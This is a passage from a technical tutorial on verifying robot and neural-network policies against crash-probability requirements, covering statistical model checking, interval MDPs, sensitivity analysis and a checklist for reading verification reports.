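| Bouncing ball | 20 | octagons | 0.1 | yes | 6,273 | 0 | 33 min |
| Cruise control | 7 | boxes | 0.5 | yes | 3,776 | 0.62 | 29 min |
| Cruise control | 7 | boxes | 0.33 | no | 24,184 | 0.040 | 176 min |
| Cruise control | 7 | octagons | 0.33 | no | 16,899 | 0.031 | 152 min |
| Pendulum | 6 | boxes | 0.5 | no | 16,695 | 0.057 | 69 min |

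All the cruise-control rows concern the same task, but their bounds range from 0.031 to 0.62. A high bound is therefore no evidence that a policy is dangerous, and an engineer should try finer regions before retraining. A low bound proves that the risk is low only up to the time limit, so a car that keeps its distance for seven steps may still hit the car in front on the eighth.

If no abstraction of the whole run is feasible, the engineer can still verify single decisions. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes step-wise checks, which test whether the network can choose a forbidden action anywhere in a region of inputs, without considering what happens afterwards. These checks give no crash probability, but they can rule out actions in the MDP. Suppose a check proves that the network never makes the robot drive fast in the passage. The worst remaining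 policy is then (short, slow, direct), with a crash probability of 1/18, so the robot meets its limit whatever the network does in s0 and s2.

### Estimating the probability from runs

Statistical model checking simulates the policy many times and counts the crashes. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns et al., 2025) stresses that the method's memory use does not grow with the number of states, so it can easily handle models with billions of them.

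The number of runs depends on the accuracy. By the Hoeffding bound, the estimate is within ε of the true probability with confidence 1 − δ if the number of runs is at least

ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Estimating a probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes 18,445 runs, and to within 0.001 takes about 1.84 million. The 95% confidence means that if the procedure were repeated many times, at least 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true value.

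The first number is enough for the robot's original policy, whose crash probability of 0.139 is far above the limit of 0.1. The randomised policy's crash probability of 0.097 is only 0.003 below the limit, so showing that it meets the limit requires an error of about 0.003, which takes 205,000 runs.

When the policy is a neural network, researchers call the method deep statistical model checking. The network chooses the action at each step of the simulation, and the simulator draws the next state. This works for networks of any size, and a network that randomises needs no special treatment. But it can require many more queries than building the chain. A run of the robot contains 2.2 decisions on average, so 18,445 runs need about 41,000 queries, while building the whole chain needs three. For a slow deterministic policy such as a language model, the program should store each answer and reuse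 it when the state recurs.

### Rare crashes and long runs

An estimate with an error of up to 0.01 is useless if the probability of a crash is one in a million. The 18,445 runs that guarantee this error with 95% confidence have a 98% chance of containing no crash. It takes about 3 million runs without a crash to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the probability is at most one in a million. Estimating a probability of one in a million to within 10% of its value, with the same confidence, takes about 384 million runs.

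Importance sampling can reduce the number of simulation runs needed by simulating a modified model in which crashes are common and correcting for the change. For example, if all the crashes come from one fault, the program can raise the probability of a crash from 10⁻⁶ to 0.1 and count each crash as 10⁻⁵. A few thousand runs are then enough for the same accuracy. But the engineer has to know which fault to make more likely. Crashes with an unknown cause remain rare in the modified model, and the simulation will probably miss them.

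Long runs cause another error. The robot at the crossing has a crash probability of 10⁻⁷ per step and 0.5 overall, and it waits 5 million steps on average. If the simulator stops each run after 1,000 steps and counts unfinished runs as safe, it will estimate the crash probability at about 0.0001. D'Argenio and colleagues restrict their method to models in which every run ends with probability 1, because detecting endless loops would take more memory.

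### What sampled failures can replace

Sampled failures are often good enough for debugging and retraining. They show typical ways the policy fails, and more probable failures appear in the sample more often.

Sampled paths can form a strict counterexample if the transition probabilities are known. The program removes duplicates, multiplies the probabilities along each path and adds the results. A hundred runs of the robot will almost certainly include both of its most probable crashes. Their exact total probability of 0.125 proves the violation without statistical error. In the leader-election model with four processes and eight numbers, about 3,000 runs would be enough to find the 2,049 distinct paths needed for a threshold of 0.5.

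Sampling fails to produce a counterexample when the probability of violation is spread over too many paths. If each violating path has a probability of at most 10⁻⁹, a million distinct paths have a combined probability of at most 0.001. The simulation may still show with high confidence that the policy crashes too often, but the sampled paths don't have enough combined probability to prove it. Sampling also can't show that a counterexample is the smallest, or that no crash is possible.

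### Sampling policies as well as runs

Simulating an MDP requires a policy to choose the actions. Lightweight strategy sampling represents each policy as a random 32-bit number. Whenever the simulation reaches a state with several actions, the program combines this number with the state and uses a hash function, which scrambles the bits in a reproducible way, to pick an action. The same number always gives the same action in the same state, so the program can simulate a deterministic policy without storing a table of its decisions. It evaluates many numbers and keeps the policies with the best or worst results.

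For the robot, one policy in eight is the worst one, so 20 random policies will include it with probability 93%. In a larger model, the chance of sampling the worst policy can be negligible. If the worst case requires a particular one of two actions in each of 40 states, only about one policy in a trillion qualifies. Finding a policy that crashes too often shows that the MDP can violate the requirement, but failing to find one does not show that all policies are safe.

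Testing many policies also makes chance errors more likely. With 100 policies and 95% confidence for each, about five of the intervals may be wrong. To have 95% confidence in all 100 intervals together, the program can test each policy at 99.95% confidence, which raises the number of runs per policy from 18,445 to 41,471.

D'Argenio and colleagues extended the method to several goals at once, such as using a satellite as much as possible without draining its battery. The extended method approximates the Pareto front, the set of trade-offs in which no goal can improve unless another gets worse. In finite time, it can guarantee only that the trade-offs it finds are achievable, and there may be better ones. It produced useful results for models that were too large for Storm's multi-objective check.

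### Current limits and the choice of a method

Explicit checking remains the best option while the chain fits into memory. In the 2025 certificate experiments described earlier, most runs on models with more than 10 million states exceeded 15 minutes, although checks without a certificate can handle somewhat larger models. Hensel, Junges and colleagues, who develop Storm, report in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) that it solved more problems than its competitors in the 2019 comparison QComp and was generally faster, but that comparison is now seven years old. They also write that no single method suits every model, so Storm offers explicit states, decision diagrams and a mixture of the two. It does not include statistical model checking, but an engineer can use `modes`, the simulator that D'Argenio and colleagues extended, for that.

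It makes sense to start with a small version of the model, compare several methods on it, and increase one variable at a time. The sizes in the table are rough guides.

| Problem | Method | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 10 million states, fast policy | Build and solve the whole chain | The probability, or sound bounds on both sides |
| Slow policy, violation suspected | K⁎ or XBF, which build part of the chain | Can prove a violation but not safety |
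| Billions of states, regular model, simple policy rules | Decision diagrams | As for the whole chain, if the diagrams stay small |
| A few short crashing paths, no neural network | SAT or SMT search | Can prove a violation; safety only up to a deadline |
| Many discrete states, neural policy with known weights | Predicate abstraction | Upper and lower bounds |
| Two to four continuous variables, small network | Boxes or octagons | An upper bound for about 6 to 20 steps |
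| Any size, frequent crashes, runs that end | Statistical model checking | An estimate with a stated error and confidence |
| Any size, no fixed policy | Strategy sampling | With stated confidence, that some policy violates the limit; never that all are safe |

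## Judging whether the verdict holds outside the model

Every guarantee so far is about a model. For the robot that drives slowly through the passage, the full verdict is that under the policy (short, slow, direct), starting from s0 in the model with the listed probabilities, it eventually crashes with probability 1/18, which is within the limit of 0.1. The policy, model, requirement and initial state are all part of this verdict, so changing any of them requires a new check. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes the task as proving that a given controller in a given environment meets a specification from every state in a given initial set. Whether a real robot in a real building also meets the limit depends on how well each part of the verdict matches that robot and building.

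### How far off the numbers can be

Suppose the crash probability of 0.05 for driving slowly through the passage is only a guess. Let q be the true value, with the difference taken from the probability of reaching the goal. Then

p(s0) = 0.5 · (q + 0.2 · p(s0)) + 0.025,

which gives p(s0) = (1 + 20q)/36. This reaches 0.1 when q is 0.13, so the passage could be more than two and a half times as dangerous as assumed and the robot would still meet the limit. The engineer can repeat the calculation for the other numbers, changing one at a time.

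| Number in the model | Assumed value | The verdict holds up to |
|---|---|---|
| Crash in the passage, driving slowly | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Crash in the hall, driving direct | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Return from the passage to the start | 0.2 | any possible value |
| Short route leads to the passage | 0.5 | any possible value |

Changing one number at a time can hide a problem. If both crash probabilities are 0.1, each is within its own limit, but the robot crashes with probability 0.111. Their sum must not exceed 0.18.

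In a model with thousands of uncertain numbers, partial derivatives show which ones most affect the result. For the robot, the derivative is 5/9 for each of the two crash probabilities but only 0.03 for the return to the start, so further testing should concentrate on crashes. In *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains*, Badings, Junges and colleagues (2023) compute such derivatives for models with over a million states. Their method can also find the k parameters with the highest derivatives without computing every derivative, and they use the results to guide further learning.

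### From test drives to intervals

The likely size of the error depends on the data. Suppose the engineer records 120 slow drives through the passage and 120 direct drives through the hall, with six crashes in each place, and knows the other probabilities. The Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to turn such counts into a confidence interval, gives the following results, with an overall confidence of 95% in every row.

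| Test data | Interval for each crash probability | Robot's crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| 120 drives and 6 crashes in each place | 0.016 to 0.115 | 0.018 to 0.127 |
| 400 drives and 20 crashes in each place | 0.029 to 0.080 | 0.032 to 0.089 |
| 120 drives and 6 crashes in each place, same cause | 0.026 to 0.086 | 0.029 to 0.095 |

The first row does not support the verdict, although both intervals end below 0.13. With 400 drives in each place, the results do support it. The last row applies if one fault, such as a sensor failure, causes the crashes in both places at the same rate. The engineer can then pool the 240 drives, which narrows the interval enough to support the verdict.

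A model with such ranges is an interval MDP. It represents every ordinary MDP whose probabilities lie within the ranges and add up to 1. Robust MDPs also allow sets of distributions with other shapes. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of probabilities as the move of an adversary, called nature, that tries to make the policy fail.

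Nature cannot always set every dangerous transition to its upper bound, because the total must be 1. Suppose a slow drive leads to a crash with probability 0.02 to 0.08, back to the start with 0.15 to 0.25, and to the goal with 0.70 to 0.80. The worst case is computed like this:

1. Give each next state its lower bound. This uses 0.87 and leaves 0.13.
2. Give as much of the remainder as possible to the most dangerous next state. The crash state takes 0.06 and reaches its upper bound of 0.08.
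3. Continue with the next most dangerous state. The start takes the remaining 0.07 and ends up with 0.22, while the goal stays at 0.70.

The checker does this for every state in each round of value iteration, because the order of danger can change as the values change. With the hall unchanged, the robot's highest crash probability is 0.073.

If a transition's probability range includes zero, nature can remove the transition altogether. Suppose the robot must visit its charger again and again, and finds it on each trip with a probability between 0.001 and 0.1. Even in the worst case, it will keep finding the charger. If the range starts at 0, nature can ensure that it never finds the charger. Bahmani and colleagues show that ordinary MDP techniques still work when no transition can be removed, but the general case requires solving a game against nature.

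### Confidence in the whole verdict

The intervals have to share the allowed error, as when testing many policies at once. In the first two rows of the table, each interval gets half of the 5%, so its confidence is 97.5%. For an overall confidence of 99.9% with a million uncertain transitions, each interval may fail with probability at most one in a billion. By the Hoeffding bound, this takes only about 2.8 times as many samples per transition as a single interval with 99.9% confidence. The greater difficulty is usually visiting every relevant state often enough.

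Testing until the result looks good invalidates this calculation. An engineer might compute the intervals after 100 drives, continue if they are too wide, and stop as soon as the robot passes. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) found this mistake in most earlier methods for checking unknown MDPs. They prove that, for some transition probabilities, recomputing standard high-confidence intervals after every sample will eventually produce one that excludes the true value.

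Their remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with the stated confidence, are all correct together however long testing continues. They report needing 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous state of the art, but that figure uses whichever of their methods did best on each model. Their best single method needed 1.3 times as many samples as that, so it needed about 38 times fewer than the previous state of the art.

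No amount of data can rule out a transition too rare to have appeared in it. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) considers a fixed policy that must reach its target with probability 1, and proves that, without further information about the MDP, samples cannot provide even a probabilistic guarantee for a certificate. The usual solution, which *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes, is to assume a minimum probability for every transition that exists. Seeing a given transition at least once with 95% confidence takes about 300 tries if the minimum is 0.01, and about 30,000 if it is 0.0001. The engineer has to justify this minimum from knowledge of the system, because the samples cannot establish it.

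### A study with shared causes

Intervals can be too wide to be useful even with a lot of data. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) narrows them by using known relations between probabilities. In one of its models, a Mars rover communicates through two unreliable satellite channels. The rover's chance of success at each position is a weighted sum of the two channels' reliabilities, with known weights. Every interval from the data therefore restricts the same two unknown reliabilities, and the method keeps only the values that fit all the intervals.

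The table shows bounds on the probability that a policy meets its requirement, based on 100,000 simulated runs of each model and an overall confidence of 99.9%. The simpler method pools data only for transitions with exactly the same formula, as in the robot example.

| Model | States | Pooling only | All relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 5,463 | 0.670 to 0.814 | 0.719 to 0.767 |
| Aircraft | 294,458 | 0.628 to 0.920 | 0.754 to 0.850 |
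| Mars rover | 191,868 | 0 to 0.797 | 0.488 to 0.515 |
| Mars rover | 1,749,083 | 0 to 0.877 | 0.599 to 0.635 |

When the analysis takes the channels into account, it proves from the same data that the rover succeeds with a probability of at least 0.488, so a guaranteed success probability of 0 is not evidence that the rover fails. Including the channels raised the computing time on the smaller rover model from 92 to 115 seconds.

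The improvement depends on the assumed relations being correct, which the method partly tests. If no values fit all the intervals, the data contradict those relations. For example, suppose the robot is assumed to crash at the same rate in the passage and the hall. If the interval is 0.02 to 0.05 for the passage and 0.07 to 0.11 for the hall, no single rate fits both. At 99.9% confidence, a correct model leads to such a contradiction with probability at most 0.1%.

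### Replaying a counterexample

A counterexample may also depend on poorly estimated transitions. The model assumes that driving fast in the passage has a crash probability of 0.2. As calculated earlier, the original policy violates the limit as long as this value is above 0.13. The two most probable paths prove the violation only if it is above 0.15, and the three-state critical subsystem only if it is above 0.18. Small counterexamples leave out part of the total crash probability, so they tolerate less error in the estimate than the verdict does.

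The engineer can make a counterexample more robust by computing its probability with the lower end of each interval. Suppose 200 fast drives through the passage ended in 40 crashes, which gives a 95% interval of 0.147 to 0.262. At 0.147, the two paths have a total probability of 0.098, which is just too low to prove the violation. Adding the path that returns to the start once and then crashes in the passage raises the total to 0.106, so the three paths prove the violation for every value in the interval.

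The next step is to replay the paths in a detailed simulator or on the real system. Starting just before the doubtful transition, here at the entrance to the passage, saves the time the robot would take to get there. One replay without a crash means little, since even 14 attempts have a 4% chance of producing no crash if the crash probability is 0.2. If many more attempts produce no crash, the model may contain a danger that the real passage does not.

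Replaying whole paths is impractical when it takes hundreds of them to show the violation. But if the paths differ only in how many times they repeat a loop, they all consist of the same few transitions, and testing those transitions is enough.

Tracing causes is also harder when the probabilities are uncertain, because an action may raise the crash probability for some values and lower it for others. According to *Probability-Raising Causality for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes with PAC Guarantees* (2025), earlier verification work on uncertain systems had not considered causal analysis.

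### What intervals do not cover

Intervals account for wrong numbers in a model whose states and actions are right, but they don't help if the model omits something important. Suppose the passage is wet on one day in five, and the slow robot's crash probability there is 0.17 on wet days and 0.02 on dry ones. The average is 0.05, as in the model, and the verdict is correct for an average day. But on a wet day the robot crashes with probability 0.122. In a rainier city, it might violate the limit on most days.

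One remedy is to add the weather to the state, and another is to test the policy in a sample of different environments. In *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) learn an interval MDP for each sampled environment and combine them into one guarantee, which bounds the risk that the policy performs below a stated level in a new environment. The new environment must come from the same distribution as the sample, so a guarantee based on tests in dry cities does not cover a rainy one.

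The policy may also receive inputs that differ from those used in the check. In the sepsis study, the network received the average measurements of each patient cluster, which may not match any real patient. A delivery robot's camera may sometimes fail to recognise the passage, so that the robot drives fast there. If these failures are independent across visits, the earlier calculation for randomised driving applies, and failures are tolerable on up to 53% of visits. But a dirty lens could make the camera fail all day, and on such a day the robot would crash with probability 5/36.

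If a policy keeps learning after the check, the verdict applies only to the old version. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, gives the example of a warehouse robot that trains mainly in one corridor and later discovers a shortcut. Its learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the data contain no forklifts because the robot has rarely been there. The delivery robot would have the same problem if it had always taken the long route, because its logs would contain no drives through the passage and the crash probability there could be anything from 0 to 1. After switching to the short route, it might crash with probability up to 0.525.

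Finally, the requirement may not describe the harm that people care about. A crash probability of 1/18 per delivery meets a limit of 0.1, but over 20 deliveries the robot crashes at least once with probability 0.68. The requirement also counts a scratched wall and an injured person as the same event. Manganaris and colleagues note that complete and correct specifications are harder to write for systems that are continuous, random and only partly observable. They found specification methods that handle randomness or partial observation, but none that handle both.

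### Is an imperfect model worth checking?

Manganaris and colleagues say that discrete models for learned robot controllers quickly become too large, and they call the assumption that such a model is faithful "burdensome and unrealistic in most cases". This is a good reason not to treat a computed crash probability as a measurement of the real robot.

Using the model to choose a policy makes the problem worse. Suppose eight routes all have a true crash probability of 0.05, and the engineer estimates each from 100 drives. The lowest of the eight estimates will be about 0.022 on average, which is less than half the chosen route's true crash probability. A program that searches through millions of controllers has far more chances to pick one that looks safe because of such errors. The final policy therefore needs to be tested on data that were not used to choose it.

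An imperfect model can still be good enough to reject a policy. If it omits some ways of crashing but is otherwise accurate, the real crash probability is at least as high as the computed one, so a policy that violates the limit in the model also violates it in reality. If a model instead deliberately exaggerates every danger, a policy that passes is safe. Whether the verdict holds therefore depends on the direction of the model's errors as well as their size. A model can also be used to find which numbers need more testing, as in the sensitivity check, which is hard to do from a list of successful test drives. It therefore makes sense to check the model first, and to accept a policy only after tests on the real system support the numbers on which the verdict depends.

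Researchers increasingly propose to keep checking systems after deployment. Manganaris and colleagues describe run-time monitors, which watch the system and can stop it when it violates a requirement or is about to. They also describe falsification, the search for failing runs, which needs fewer assumptions about the system than verification does. They expect future methods to offer weaker guarantees so that they can handle larger policies and more realistic environments.

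Delgrange goes further, arguing that training a policy first and verifying it afterwards is unsuitable for changing environments. He proposes agents that learn a model of their surroundings, track how reliable the model is in each region, and collect more data or reject a policy update when the safety margin becomes too small. In an unfamiliar place, a language model would write a PRISM program describing the new conditions and correct it using counterexamples from a model checker. This is a research agenda without experiments. Observations would still be needed to show that the program describes the real warehouse, because the model checker only tests whether the program meets a requirement.

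*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a more cautious approach. It builds an interval MDP from recorded runs and uses the worst case to restrict which actions a learner may choose. The method still assumes that the engineer knows which transitions are possible.

### A checklist for reading a verification report

1. Identify the exact version of the policy, including its memory, any randomness and the rule for unavailable actions. Compare it with the version in use.
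2. Read the requirement in plain words. Check which states count as bad, whether there is a deadline, and whether the limit applies to one run, one day or the whole fleet.
3. Check that the initial states include every situation in which someone may switch the system on.
4. Ask where each important probability came from. A guess, 20 tests and 20,000 tests deserve different amounts of trust.
5. Look for the worst-case probability as well as the single estimate, and for the changes, alone and in combination, that would reverse the verdict.
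6. If the report states a confidence level, find out whether it covers all the intervals together and whether the testers fixed the number of tests in advance.
7. Ask which transitions the authors assumed to be impossible, and why.
8. Check the numerical guarantee. If there is a certificate, run an independent checker on it.
9. For a violation, ask whether anyone has replayed the counterexample. For a pass, ask for tests on data that nobody used to train or choose the policy.
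10. List the conditions that the model leaves out, such as weather, people and worn parts, and decide whether each makes the real system safer or more dangerous.
11. Find out what will trigger a new check. At a minimum, this should include a policy update, a move to a new site and a failure rate above the range in the report.
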